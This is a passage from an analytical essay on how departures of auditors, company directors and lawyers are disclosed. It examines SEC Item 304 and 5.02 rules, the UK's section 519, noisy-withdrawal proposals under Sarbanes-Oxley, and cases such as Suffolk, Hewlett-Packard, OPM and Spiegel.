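In the filing, Suffolk disclosed a disagreement with Grant Thornton over its allowance for loan losses, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Management had used a multiplier to calculate one component of the allowance. Grant Thornton told management and the audit committee that accounting rules did not permit this, and management eventually changed the method. Suffolk also reported material weaknesses in its controls for 2010, including in how it estimated loan losses and in "governance and management accountability".

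An outsider could learn from this what the two sides had argued about, who had given way and which figure was affected, far more than anyone could learn from EY's letter about Super Micro. But investors already knew about most of the trouble. Months earlier, Suffolk had restated its 2010 profit to $6.2 million, nearly $9 million less than it had first reported, because it had set aside too little for bad loans (American Banker's *Suffolk 2010 Profit Plunges 59% After Restatement*). Suffolk also faced at least three shareholder lawsuits and an SEC inquiry into its late filings, according to Newsday. It therefore had less to lose by describing the dispute than a company whose accounts nobody had yet questioned.

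The filing is also carefully worded. Suffolk wrote that the audit committee had advised Grant Thornton that the dispute "was not a factor" in the decision, rather than stating directly that it wasn't one. Grant Thornton could confirm receiving this message without having any view on whether it was true. An auditor knows what it argued about with a client, but it can't observe the audit committee's motives, so its letter is a poor check on them.

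The press release did not mention that there had been a disagreement. Suffolk Bancorp (2012) quoted its chief executive, who said the change was "not a result of any disagreement" with the accountants and thanked Grant Thornton for its work. Anyone who read only the release could easily have concluded that there had been no disagreement.

### How investors and new auditors respond

In the 1980s, researchers began to test whether investors learned anything from these disclosures. *A market test of investor reaction to disagreements* (Smith and Nichols, 1982) found a significant fall in share prices in the week that companies disclosed a disagreement on Form 8-K. Smith and Nichols concluded that the disclosure was useful to investors, and noted that earlier research had been inconclusive.

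Other early work gave the requirement less support. One study compared companies that changed auditors with matched companies that did not. It found some sign that share prices fell around auditor changes in general, but its results did not support requiring companies to list their disagreements. *The determinants of the market reaction to an announcement of a change*, a dissertation on companies listed on the two main New York exchanges between 1980 and 1986, found that the price reaction depended partly on whether the company had received a qualified audit opinion or disclosed a disagreement. It grouped the two together, and a qualified opinion is already public when the auditor leaves, so the result is little evidence about the effect of disagreements alone.

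Investors learn from the same filing that the auditor has left and that there was a dispute, so the effect of the dispute is hard to isolate. Researchers have to compare these filings with others that report a departure but no dispute, and the companies in the two groups tend to differ in other ways.

Accounting firms that take over the audit offer another test, because they have money at stake if the accounts are wrong. Lei and colleagues started with 9,568 auditor changes between 2003 and 2016 and identified 1,761 that involved a disagreement. They matched each of these with a change at a similar company that had no disagreement. New auditors charged significantly more after a disagreement, even after adjusting for the client's size, debts, losses and other characteristics. If the fees are in logarithms, as the figures suggest, the difference is about 25% overall, roughly 39% when the new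 auditor is one of the Big Four, the largest international accounting firms, and 21% for other firms.

The study used a broad definition of disagreement. About 80% of the companies in the disagreement group had disclosed reportable events, and 72% had a weakness in their controls. Weak controls mean more work for an auditor, so part of the higher fee may pay for extra hours. The new auditor may also have spoken to the old one, which investors cannot do. The higher fees show that accounting firms regard these clients as riskier or more work, but they do not show that the firms learned this from the filing.

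In the same data, 21% of the 2,785 auditors that resigned left with a disagreement on record by this broad measure, compared with 17% of the 6,783 that companies dismissed. An auditor usually has a stronger reason to resign than a company has to change auditors, so the gap would probably be much wider if the filings captured what auditors knew. Investors had to interpret about four out of five resignations without a disclosed dispute.

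### When the auditor goes and what the company discloses

Jeffrey Burks of the University of Notre Dame and Jennifer Stevens of Ohio University tested whether these filings help predict trouble. They studied dismissals because companies label the vast majority of auditor changes that way, and because a dismissal is harder to interpret than a resignation. They divided the year into periods and checked which companies later restated their accounts, reported material weaknesses or lost their stock exchange listing. They then compared two possible warning signs, the date of the dismissal and any problems the company disclosed in its filing.

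The date of an auditor's dismissal helped predict restatements. In a sample of some 1,400 dismissals, those in the second half of the financial year, or during the audit work after it ended, raised the chance of a later restatement by about 40% (Roddel 2021, *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*, a summary from Notre Dame). Companies normally choose their auditor early in the year, soon after filing the previous year's accounts. A company that dismisses its auditor in the autumn has usually changed its mind within months, and a dispute is a likely reason.

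According to the abstract reproduced in Marsh's *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*, the problems that companies disclosed had no additional power to predict restatements or delistings. Companies that dismissed their auditors late were also no more likely to disclose a dispute than companies that dismissed them early.

An earlier version of the study found effects in the same direction as the published version, but they seem to have been larger. It used 3,976 dismissals from the financial years 2001 to 2012. The trade magazine CFO reported that late dismissals roughly doubled the odds of a restatement over the next two years and more than quadrupled the odds of a material weakness. Doubling the odds is a larger effect than a 40% rise in probability unless more than four in ten of the companies that dismiss their auditors early restate anyway.

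Even the published 40% increase makes timing only a modest signal. Suppose that 10 of every 100 companies that dismiss their auditors early go on to restate their accounts. With a 40% increase, 14 of every 100 companies that dismiss them late would restate. An investor who sold shares after every late dismissal would be reacting to a false alarm in 86 of every 100 cases, at least as far as restatements go.

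"Useless" is also a strong word for the disclosures. Burks attributes their failure to companies disclosing auditors' concerns too rarely and inconsistently for a pattern to emerge. But rarity also makes a real pattern hard to detect. If only 70 of the 1,400 filings had disclosed a problem, and 10% of companies normally restated, seven restatements would be expected among the 70. If disclosure were as strong a warning as late timing, the expected number would be ten, and chance could easily produce that difference.

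Some disclosed disagreements should not predict a restatement, because the company may have already fixed its accounts. At Suffolk, for example, the auditor won the argument and the bank changed its method. A company that removes its auditor before the argument ends may still have to restate its accounts. The rule covers both cases in principle, but the company that removed its auditor has much more reason to claim there was no disagreement.

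Kim, Mande and Son (2023), in *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year-end audit fieldwork*, sorted auditor changes between 2003 and 2017 into those made after the end of the financial year, with the audit already under way, those made in the last quarter and those made earlier. Changes during the audit made up about 10% of the total. The companies that made them were riskier, more likely to restate their accounts in the new auditor's first year and more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. Yet they disclosed fewer problems than companies that changed auditors in the last quarter, which in turn disclosed fewer than those that changed earlier. The rarity of disagreements does not easily explain this pattern. Suffolk, the paper's opening example, changed auditors during the audit and is an exception to the pattern.

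Share prices fell more after changes during the audit than after other changes, so investors seem to have partly understood what the timing meant. However, *CFO* reports that in the earlier Notre Dame version, prices kept drifting after the filings, which suggests that investors did not react fully at first.

Timing is informative mainly because the company has less control over it than over the filing's wording. A dispute that begins in February, when auditors are examining the year-end figures, cannot have caused a dismissal the previous May. The company must also report a dismissal within four days. The required form is therefore useful evidence even when companies fill it with stock phrases, because they must still disclose when the relationship ended.

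That evidence could weaken as companies learn how investors read it. *CFO* presented the research as advice to finance chiefs, suggesting they might want to dismiss an auditor before the end of the second quarter to avoid suspicion. Honest companies can easily do this, so a late dismissal would become a stronger sign of trouble. But an early dismissal would become less reassuring, because companies that see trouble coming can also follow the advice.

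Burks and Stevens doubt that another change to the rule would help, since the SEC has already revised it several times. They suggest that regulators ask individual companies why they dismissed their auditors. When the SEC asked Blue Wave Group in 2010, the company replied that its auditor had overstated its expertise, lacked "the work ethic that the company felt was needed" and assigned a main contact who was still in school. It said it had kept the firm on because its annual report was due. This was still the company's own account, but it was specific enough for the auditor to dispute, and the SEC publishes such exchanges.

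### The British rule that the auditor explains

Under section 519 of Britain's Companies Act 2006, the departing auditor makes the first statement about the exit and sends it to the company. Under the original wording, the auditor had to give the "circumstances" connected with leaving. Auditors of companies without a stock market listing could instead state that there were no circumstances that shareholders or creditors needed to know about.

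Amendments that took effect in October 2015 require a departing auditor's statement to give its reasons for leaving, rather than the circumstances. An auditor leaving a "public interest company" (broadly, a listed company, bank or insurer) must always give reasons, and its resignation has no effect without them. An auditor leaving any other company must give reasons unless it leaves at the normal end of its term, or it both leaves for a reason the law treats as harmless, such as giving up audit work, and has nothing that shareholders or creditors need to know. The statement must include details of anything they do need to know.

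The company cannot edit the statement. Within 14 days, it must either send copies to everyone entitled to receive its accounts or ask a court to block the statement's circulation. The court can block it if the auditor is using the statement to give needless publicity to defamatory material. If the company does not go to court, the auditor sends a copy to the public companies register. An auditor that fails to provide a required statement commits an offence.

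Section 519 closes two gaps in the American rule. It requires reasons for the auditor's departure, and they must come from the auditor, which has less interest than the company in making the company look good. The auditor also does not have to wait for the company to make a claim before it can speak. But section 519 has no equivalent of Item 304's list of reportable events. An American company whose auditor no longer trusts what management tells it must disclose that specific fact. A British auditor decides how to describe its own reasons and may choose a brief, bland statement.

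In 1999, Dunn and colleagues found that very few British auditors' resignation letters mentioned a problem shareholders ought to know about, which suggests that many auditors preferred to say nothing. The law when those letters were written required a statement but let the auditor judge whether anything was worth reporting. Since 2015, auditors have had less room to say nothing, at least at large companies. But they still risk a dispute with the former client, possibly in court, and still have to win business from other managers who may read what they wrote. Large British companies must also put their audits out to tender every ten years and change firms at least every twenty, so an auditor can often truthfully cite these rules as its reason for leaving.

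## Company directors who resign over a disagreement

Directors sit in the meetings where a company decides what to do about a serious problem, so outsiders can learn at least as much from a director's exit as from an auditor's. If a director of a US-listed company leaves because of a disagreement with it, Item 5.02(a) of Form 8-K requires the company to say what the disagreement was about. Companies very rarely report such disagreements.

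### When the company must describe the dispute

Item 5.02(a) of *Form 8-K* applies when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies or practices", but only if an executive officer of the company knows about the disagreement. The item also covers directors whom the company removes for cause.

The company must give the date of the resignation, list the board committees the director sat on, and briefly describe the circumstances it believes wholly or partly caused the director to leave. If the director has written to the company about those circumstances, the company must file the letter too. It must show the director its account by the day it files, invite a written response, and publish any response within two business days of receiving it.

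When a director leaves in any other circumstances, Item 5.02(b) requires the company to disclose only the departure and its date. The same rule applies to senior executives, whatever their reason for leaving. If the safety chief of a listed AI lab quit in protest, the lab would have to describe the disagreement only if the chief also sat on its board.

A director who wants to leave quietly can usually do so. If the director hides the dispute from the executives and cites "personal reasons", the company has no known disagreement to report. If the executives know about the dispute, they still have a duty to report it, however polite the director's letter is. But the company describes only what it believes caused the exit, and a letter citing personal reasons gives it an excuse to conclude that there was nothing to describe. Unlike the rule on auditors, the rule on directors does not require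 the company to state that there was no disagreement, so a company can hide a dispute by leaving it out.

The rule was even weaker before August 2004. A company had to disclose a dispute only if the director described it in a letter and asked the company to make it public, as Gerdes explains in *Boardroom Brawls*, a University of Alabama article. The SEC had proposed the broader disclosure requirement in 1978, backed down when companies objected, and returned to it after the collapse of Enron and other corporate scandals.

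### Tom Perkins and Hewlett-Packard

Tom Perkins, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, resigned from the board of Hewlett-Packard (HP) in the middle of a meeting on 18 May 2006. The SEC's order settling its case against the company, *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007), describes what happened. HP had been investigating who was leaking board discussions to the press. Perkins, who chaired the board's nominating and governance committee, believed that he and the chairman, Patricia Dunn, had agreed to deal privately with whoever was responsible. Instead, Dunn took the findings to the full board, and the board learned which director it was.

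During about 90 minutes of discussion, Perkins repeatedly objected that the director should have received a private warning. He also thought the offence was too minor to justify asking the director to resign. The board voted by secret ballot to do so anyway, and Perkins resigned and walked out.

HP's outside lawyer, Larry Sonsini, later asked Perkins how to describe his exit. Fortune's *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe* (2007) recounts the conversation, drawing on the journalist James Stewart's account. Sonsini said that HP would not have to disclose a personal matter, and asked whether the dispute was with the company. Perkins replied that it was between him and "Pattie", meaning Dunn, and added, "Just say I resigned." He asked only that HP not claim he was leaving to spend more time with his children.

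HP reported Perkins's resignation under Item 5.02(b) in its 22 May filing and gave no reason. The company had concluded, on its lawyers' advice, that he disagreed only with its chairman.

Perkins and SEC staff later questioned whether that disclosure was adequate. On 6 September, HP filed a second *Form 8-K* about the resignation, under the heading "Other Events", with the information it had left out in May. The leak investigation then became a national scandal because HP's investigators had obtained the phone records of directors and journalists by impersonating them.

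In May 2007, the SEC found that HP had broken the rule. Perkins had disagreed with the decisions to present the findings to the full board and to ask the director to resign. Both decisions concerned HP's governance and its policies on sensitive information, so his quarrel with Dunn was also a disagreement with the company. The SEC did not have to prove that HP meant to mislead anyone. HP settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and the only sanction was an order not to break the rule again.

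The case exposed a weakness in the director's right of reply. A company must offer a director the chance to respond only if there was a disagreement, and the company is the first to decide whether there was. HP's choice of Item 5.02(b) also let it skip showing Perkins its account. The auditor's letter is a stronger check because the company must ask for one whenever an auditor leaves.

If the company had filed properly in May, investors would have learned about the leak investigation more than three months earlier. They probably would not have learned the worst part, which was how the investigators got their evidence, because the objections the SEC recorded were only about how the board treated a colleague.

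### How often companies report a dispute

Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, collected 54,404 Form 8-K filings made between 2016 and 2024 by companies now in the S&P 500. They found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives. Companies disclosed a disagreement in only four of these, or about 0.1%.

The true rate for directors is somewhat higher. The total includes executives, whose disputes companies do not have to report, and the four cases involved 12 directors, because six left the pipeline operator Williams together and four left Bio-Rad Laboratories. The sample also omits companies that collapsed or dropped out of the index, where disputes are probably more common. Eckstein and Granov cite an earlier estimate that only 1.6% of independent directors' resignations between 2004 and 2012 came with a stated dispute.

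Nobody knows how many of those 98 involved an undisclosed disagreement. Eckstein and Granov point to Peter Thiel, who left the board of Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2022. Meta reported only that he would not stand for re-election, but later news reports said he had challenged the company's focus on the metaverse, its virtual-reality project, at a board meeting before he left. But a company has to describe a disagreement only if it helped cause the exit, and newspapers reported at the time that Thiel was leaving to support political candidates. Their other main example, a Tesla chief accounting officer who quit within a month, was not a director, so Tesla had no duty to describe any dispute with him.

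There is better evidence that the wording of the rule affects how much companies disclose. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, note that in one collection of 168 director resignations from 1995 to 2006, more than 42% came from the last two years, after the SEC had broadened the trigger. That is about 35 a year, compared with about ten a year before. The scandals that prompted the new rule may also have made directors more willing to quarrel with management, so the rule probably does not explain the whole increase.

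That collection was an early version of the data behind *Boardroom brawls* (Agrawal and Chen, 2017), the main study of what directors disagree about. According to Gerdes, they started with about 1,100 resignations that came with a letter and identified 181 that arose from a dispute. The directors objected to how the board functioned, to managers who put their own interests ahead of shareholders', and to financial policy or strategy. Many wrote frankly, while their companies tended to disclose the minimum.

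The four recent cases concern similar matters. The Williams directors had failed to oust the chief executive, a director of the utility PG&E objected to its keeping a consulting firm, and a director of the pharmacy chain Walgreens complained that the company had excluded him from meetings by refusing to class him as independent. Bio-Rad's filing referred only to "executive personnel and corporate governance matters". An overseer who has to keep the details secret could use a line like that to show outsiders where to look without revealing what happened. At Williams and PG&E, though, the press had reported on the conflict or the coming departures before the company filed, so investors learned less from the filings than they might have.

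### How investors respond and what happens next

Dewally and Peck studied 52 press announcements from 1990 to 2003 in which outside directors, who neither work for the company nor have close ties to its managers, resigned. In half of them, the director left for what the researchers classed as "conflict" reasons, such as uncooperative management or a regulatory investigation. In the rest, the director was too busy or left for health or family reasons.

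After the conflict announcements, share prices fell by an average of 3.1% over three days relative to the market. After the other announcements, they rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Investors therefore seem to have believed directors who said they were busy, and the researchers found no sign that these directors were covering for bad managers. Their companies showed some weakness in performance but no evidence of inflated earnings or excessive pay.

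About seven of the announcements gave no reason, and the researchers counted these as conflicts. Share prices fell by about 1% on average over two days, but the median change was close to zero. With so few cases, one or two large falls could account for most of the average.

Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied bland exits in *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* and concluded that directors' concern for their own reputations may conflict with shareholders' interests. An earlier version of the paper reports that directors were more likely to resign when they had strong reputations and the company was about to do badly. When the director gave no reason, or an ambiguous or unverifiable one, the company tended to perform poorly both before and after the resignation. Share prices fell immediately and analysts cut their forecasts, which Bar-Hava and colleagues take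 as a sign that investors at least partly see through the excuses. Investors reacted less when the company was also reporting good results or when more information about it was available.

An innocent director can avoid some of this suspicion by giving a reason that outsiders can check, such as a new full-time job. Citing "personal reasons" does not help, because a director who has found a fraud can say the same.

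*The dark side of outside directors* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010) found that companies which unexpectedly lost a director later had worse share returns and operating results. They were also more likely to restate their earnings, suffer an extreme fall in their share price or face a securities fraud lawsuit. The proposed explanation is that directors who see bad news coming leave to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work. If so, a resignation is useful evidence even when the director did not mean to warn anyone. But the findings do not show how many surprise departures were false alarms.

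The companies in Agrawal and Chen's disputes also fared badly. Their share prices fell significantly when the news came out, especially when the dispute was about strategy, financing or managers' self-interest. Their operating performance was poor for up to a year before and after, and they were more likely to lose their stock exchange listing in the following year.

Dewally and Peck's results were more hopeful. In the six months after a director left over a conflict, management changes became more frequent and share prices did better than the market. Both sets of results can be right, since a share price can recover on news of better management before the business improves. The evidence of recovery comes from only 26 announcements, though, and some of those companies might have replaced their managers anyway.

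### What speaking out costs a director

Directors who resigned in protest lost a net 85% of their board seats over the next five years, according to research by Cassandra Marshall that Eckstein and Granov cite. The average S&P 500 director earned about $321,000 in 2023. At that rate, a director who would otherwise have held two other such seats could be losing more than $500,000 a year by the end of the period. Some of the loss may be due to age or association with a troubled company. But Eckstein and Granov also cite research in which directors who dissented and stayed on the board later gained outside opportunities, which suggests that resigning publicly causes some of the loss.

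The risk of speaking out makes a stated dispute more likely to be serious, but it also makes a bland exit more likely to hide a serious dispute. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 departing directors leave over a serious dispute. If speaking out carried little risk, perhaps 50 of them would do it, as would 18 of the other 900 over petty quarrels. A stated dispute would then be serious 74% of the time, and about 5% of bland exits would hide a serious one. Now suppose that speaking out is risky, and only ten of the 100 and two of the 900 do it. A stated dispute is then serious 83% of the time, but investors hear about only ten serious disputes instead of 50. The share of bland exits that hide one rises to 9%, so directors who left for personal reasons face more suspicion.

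Dewally and Peck give a reason to think that speaking out is less damaging overall for directors with a serious concern, as Spence's argument requires. The directors in their conflict cases were mostly in their mid-fifties, and many had a background in finance or sat on the audit or compensation committee. Such a director has years of career left and could suffer badly for staying silent if the company's accounts turn out to be wrong. Eckstein and Granov think that fear of looking like troublemakers usually keeps directors quiet. Both could be true if directors speak out mainly when they expect the trouble to become public anyway, which would fit how often the press reports the trouble first.

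Agrawal and Chen found that entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and investment bankers were more likely to be involved in disputes. Many of them, like Perkins, would lose little by giving up a board seat, so their protests are weaker evidence of a grave problem.

The threat of a lawsuit is less useful for sorting, because it is greatest for directors of companies in deep trouble. In 2013, two Delaware judges refused to dismiss claims against directors who had resigned from such companies. At Puda Coal, the independent directors discovered that the chairman had allegedly taken and sold most of the company's assets. They resigned instead of suing him, which left him as the only director. At Fuqi International, some directors had resigned explicitly over management's handling of an investigation, but the judge did not distinguish them from those who left quietly. Neither judge decided that the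 directors were liable or set a clear test for when resigning is a breach of duty. This uncertainty discourages resignations at the companies where they would be most informative to outsiders, although there is a good argument for making directors stay and fight.

Eckstein and Granov propose that the SEC require every filing about a director's departure to say whether the director left over a disagreement. The director would have to sign the company's account or publish a different one, and both sides would risk penalties for hiding a dispute. Unlike the loss of board seats, these penalties would make silence riskier only for directors who have something to report, so a bland exit statement would be more reassuring. But a company and a director who both wanted silence could still sign the same bland statement, and Eckstein and Granov found few cases in which the SEC had enforced even the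 existing rule.

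## Lawyers who withdraw and disown their documents

Lawyers who discover that a client is committing fraud have conflicting duties to keep the client's secrets and to avoid helping with the fraud. Resigning seems to satisfy both, but if nobody outside learns why the lawyer left, the client can hire another one.

OPM Leasing Services was a New York company that borrowed money to buy computers and leased them to businesses. Its owners, Myron Goodman and Mordecai Weissman, obtained many of the loans with forged leases, and both later pleaded guilty. The New York Times Magazine's *Ethics and The Law* describes the scheme as one of the most massive corporate frauds in American history. OPM's law firm had handled the paperwork for many of the loans. After learning of the fraud, it eventually resigned in 1980, but it did not warn the lenders or the firm that replaced it. The new lawyers started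 work without knowing about the fraud, and OPM continued to borrow dishonestly.

The first firm could argue that the rules required it to stay silent. Even two decades later, Simon (2003) thought in *Proposed SEC Standards* that most states' ethics rules might not let a departing lawyer warn a successor. A quiet exit can even help a dishonest client, because the client gains the backing of a new firm whose reputation the fraud has not yet damaged.

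### Leaving noisily

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main association of US lawyers, publishes Model Rules that most states adapt into binding rules. *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers after Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cramton, Cohen and Koniak, 2004) describes how the ABA's position on client fraud changed. Until 1974, its code required lawyers to disclose a fraud if the client had used their services to commit it and refused to put it right. The ABA then reversed this and told them to keep quiet. The first Model Rules, in 1983, had no exception letting lawyers reveal a client's fraud to prevent or repair the damage.

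A comment attached to the confidentiality rule makes a small exception, allowing a lawyer to give notice of having withdrawn and to "withdraw or disaffirm any opinion, document, affirmation, or the like". Disaffirming a document means announcing that one no longer stands behind it.

In 1992, the ABA's Formal Opinion 92-366 turned this permission into a duty in some cases. Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to assist a client's crime or fraud, and Rule 1.16(a) requires the lawyer to withdraw if carrying on would break the rules. But resigning may not be enough, because if a lender is still relying on a letter the lawyer now knows to be false, leaving the letter in place could itself assist the fraud. The lawyer must then disown it, to put the lender "on notice that something is wrong", but is not allowed to say what. The duty applies even if the client has already fired the lawyer.

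Suppose a bank holds a law firm's letter confirming that a computer lease is valid. The firm then writes to the bank that it has withdrawn as the leasing company's lawyer and no longer stands behind that letter. The bank still doesn't know whether the lease is a forgery, a duplicate or merely defective, but it knows which lease to worry about and can telephone the business that supposedly signed it. The second letter is much more useful than a notice of resignation alone, which would not identify the lease.

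The ABA holds that disowning a document does not, by itself, reveal confidential information. That is hard to accept, since the notice would be pointless if the bank learned nothing from it. As Cramton and colleagues point out, the comment creates an exception that is not in the text of the rule. New York dealt with this more openly. In *‘Noisy Withdrawal’ from Client’s Fraud*, Daly (2000) points to an often overlooked provision of the state's code that lets lawyers reveal secrets, but only those "implicit" in withdrawing the document. They still can't give a reason, and Simon compares the result to a bright yellow flag.

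An outside reviewer of AI systems could use the same method, but only if it had already written a favourable assessment that the company published. The reviewer could then withdraw its assessment of one model, or of one kind of risk, to show customers where to be careful without disclosing any test results.

### What the SEC proposed

After Enron and other companies collapsed in accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 307 told the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent listed companies before it. Congress required only a duty to report wrongdoing up through the company. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002), the proposal it issued that November, went further and added a duty to withdraw noisily. An outside lawyer would have had to take these steps:

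1. Report evidence of a material violation, such as a securities fraud, to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must then investigate.
2. If the company does not respond appropriately within a reasonable time, go over the officers' heads to the full board or one of its independent committees, such as the audit committee.
3. If that fails, withdraw at once, citing "professional considerations". This step applies if the lawyer reasonably believes that the violation is continuing or about to happen, and that it is likely to cause the company or its investors substantial financial injury.
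4. Notify the SEC of the withdrawal in writing within one business day, again citing professional considerations.
5. Promptly disaffirm anything in the company's SEC filings that the lawyer helped prepare and reasonably believes may be materially false or misleading.

A lawyer employed by the company would not have had to quit, but would have had to tell the SEC within one business day that a disaffirmation was coming. If the violation was already over, withdrawal and notice would have been optional. The chief legal officer would also have had to tell any replacement lawyer that the previous one had left because of professional considerations, a warning that would have helped OPM's second law firm.

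Without the rule, the phrase "professional considerations" would mean almost nothing, because it could refer to an unpaid bill or a conflict of interest. The rule would have given it a fairly exact meaning. An SEC official who received the notice could infer that the lawyer had found evidence of a serious violation, had taken it to the top of the company and had not received an adequate answer. The lawyer would not have had to disclose any of this or sacrifice a career to be believed. The lawyer would still have lost the fee, but most of the signal's credibility would have come from the conditions that triggered it.

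A company could avoid most of this by setting up a qualified legal compliance committee before any report arrived. According to Simon, the committee needed at least one member of the audit committee and two independent directors. A lawyer who reported to it did not have to withdraw noisily if the company then did nothing. This exemption let the lawyer pass the problem to people with more authority, and the SEC expected that some notices might come from them. But it also moved the decision to warn outsiders from a lawyer, who could leave, to directors of the company under suspicion.

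### The company's version and the final rule

Most commenters on noisy withdrawal opposed it, and the vast majority asked the SEC to wait. In January 2003, the SEC adopted the duty to report up inside the company and left noisy withdrawal out. In *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), issued at the same time, the SEC asked for more comments on the original plan and offered an alternative.

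Under the alternative, the lawyer would still withdraw but would notify only the company and would not have to disaffirm any documents. The company would then have two business days to report the notice, "and the circumstances related thereto", on Form 8-K. If it didn't, the lawyer could tell the SEC, but would not have to. The trigger would also be narrower, because the lawyer would have to conclude that there was substantial evidence of a continuing or imminent violation.

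This alternative would have told investors about the lawyer's exit, whereas the original notice went to the SEC. One commenter had complained that the original plan did little to warn investors. But the alternative also let the company give the first account of the exit, as it does for auditors and directors, and did not give lawyers the right auditors have to publish a letter in reply. A company could have described the "circumstances" in a way that made the lawyer look overcautious. The SEC even asked whether independent directors should be able to withhold the report if they decided that the lawyer had acted unreasonably.

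Both versions were still pending in 2004, and the SEC has never adopted either. The final rule, in force since August 2003, instead permits a lawyer to give the SEC confidential information to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial injury, to stop perjury or fraud in an SEC proceeding, or to repair the harm from a violation that the client used the lawyer's services to commit. Also in August 2003, the ABA's delegates voted 218 to 201 to let lawyers disclose some client frauds.

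Lawyers may now explain the problem to the SEC, which is more than a noisy withdrawal would have allowed, but Cramton and colleagues expected few if any to do it. They report that lawyers who are free to disclose almost always decide not to, even when silence exposes them to lawsuits. A lawyer known for reporting clients will struggle to find new ones, and being permitted to report doesn't change that. A lawyer with a duty to report can tell the client "I have no choice", and the client knows that the next law firm would have the same duty.

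### Whether clients would stop confiding

Moser and Keller (2004), in *Sarbanes-Oxley 307*, make the main case against the proposals. They accept reporting up inside the company but argue that forced withdrawal would turn lawyers from trusted advisers into informers, so managers would tell them less. Other opponents predicted that companies would keep lawyers out of meetings where they might hear something reportable. Lawyers might also stop asking hard questions, since the answers could oblige them to resign.

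Cramton and colleagues reply that confidentiality already has large exceptions. Lawyers may reveal secrets to defend themselves or to collect a fee, and the privilege belongs to the company, so new managers or a bankruptcy trustee can waive it even if the people who spoke to the lawyers object. Large companies know this and still consult lawyers, because they can't do business without legal advice. New Jersey required lawyers to disclose some client frauds and the District of Columbia prohibited it, yet there was no evidence that clients in New Jersey told their lawyers less.

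The comparison is weaker than it looks. Cramton and colleagues report that lawyers hardly ever report their clients and are almost never disciplined for failing to do so. A New Jersey manager therefore had little reason to be more guarded than one in Washington. Managers might have behaved differently under a rule that the SEC enforced. Cramton and colleagues concede that the evidence is too thin for a firm conclusion either way.

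The same worry applies to AI companies. If an outside reviewer had to withdraw publicly whenever management ignored a serious finding, some managers would show the reviewer less. A contractual right of access would help, because the reviewer would then depend less than a lawyer does on what the client chooses to share.

### False alarms that a company cannot rebut

A lawyer can also be wrong. Moser and Keller give the example of independent directors who learn that their company is likely to lose a major customer. The lawyer thinks an upcoming filing should mention it, but the directors hope to keep or replace the customer and believe that disclosure now would do irreparable harm. If the lawyer had to withdraw, the directors would have to either publish information they honestly thought they could withhold or face an SEC investigation and a shareholder lawsuit. The company could hardly defend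 itself against a withdrawal for "professional considerations" without revealing the dispute.

Moser and Keller add that lawyers who fear being sued for assisting a fraud may withdraw "just to be safe". In a 1981 case, *In re Carter*, the SEC warned against premature resignation, reasoning that a lawyer who stays can keep pressing the client to obey the law.

How much harm this would do depends on how many lawyers would leave unnecessarily. The SEC estimated that the rule would cover about 18,200 companies and lead to about ten disclosures a year. If half of those disclosures were false alarms, five sound companies would suffer each year, or about one in 3,600. But if nervous lawyers withdrew from one sound company in every 200 each year, the SEC would receive about 91 false notices. Even if all ten of the expected disclosures were genuine, they would then make up only about 10% of the total.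 The estimate of ten was a rough figure for a paperwork calculation, so it isn't enough to show which scenario is more realistic.

The proposal gave companies some protection by requiring at least two chances to respond before a lawyer withdrew. Under the final rule, an "appropriate response" could include having another lawyer, with the board's approval, review the evidence and advise that the company had a colorable defence, roughly one that is at least arguable. In a close case like that of the lost customer, the directors could probably have met this standard and kept their lawyer.

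The original proposal also had the advantage of sending the warning to the SEC, which can demand documents and question witnesses. A bank or an investor who receives an unexplained warning can often only guess at the reason. Legal privilege would not prevent the SEC from investigating, because it protects what lawyer and client told each other, not the underlying facts. If the lawyer was mistaken, the SEC could find that out without a public accusation. The January alternative would have published the warning before the company could prove its innocence.

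### Conflict with state rules

The Conference of Chief Justices, which represents the states' highest courts, objected to the noisy-withdrawal proposal on the grounds that regulating lawyers was a job for the states. Foreign lawyers feared that it would force them to break the law at home. Moser and Keller argue that no state required a lawyer to withdraw merely because a client had not responded appropriately and financial injury was likely. The final rule only permitted lawyers to disclose information to the SEC, but the Washington State Bar Association still warned its members not to do so where state rules forbade it.

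Cramton and colleagues answer that most states' rules, read together, already required much the same thing. They cite a survey of the rules in the 50 states and the District of Columbia for cases where a client's crime or fraud is ongoing. Lawyers had to reveal confidential information in 44 of these jurisdictions, were allowed to in three, and had to resign in one. Only three jurisdictions prohibited disclosure. The survey came from the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, which insures law firms and had itself told the SEC that noisy withdrawal would conflict with state rules. The Society explained that, under the typical state rule, a lawyer may not blow the whistle in the normal sense but must do "a certain amount of flag-waving".

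The two sides were partly describing different situations. The state duties apply when a lawyer knows that continuing to act, or leaving a false document uncorrected, would assist a client's fraud. The SEC's proposal required only a reasonable belief, and it could apply to a violation in which the lawyer's work had played no part. In a flagrant case, the lawyer would have had to withdraw under either rule. The SEC's rule would mainly have added doubtful cases, which are the most likely to produce false alarms.

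### What the rule would have changed at Spiegel

Spiegel, a mail-order retailer that also owned the Eddie Bauer clothing chain, got into trouble by offering easy credit to customers who could not get it elsewhere. In February 2002, its auditor, KPMG, told the company that the audit opinion on the 2001 accounts would express substantial doubt about whether Spiegel could stay in business. The annual report containing that opinion was due at the end of March.

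Spiegel did not file the report. Cramton and colleagues base their account on the findings of Stephen Crimmins, whom a federal court later appointed to examine the company. By mid-May, Spiegel's securities lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis had advised that withholding the report was illegal. On 31 May, the directors met in Hamburg, where the controlling shareholder, Michael Otto, was based. A Kirkland partner repeated the advice by telephone, in what he later called "heated" terms. A partner from White & Case, which acted for Otto, argued against filing the report while it contained KPMG's warning. The audit committee sided with him, as did a committee of Otto and two associates that could act for the full board.

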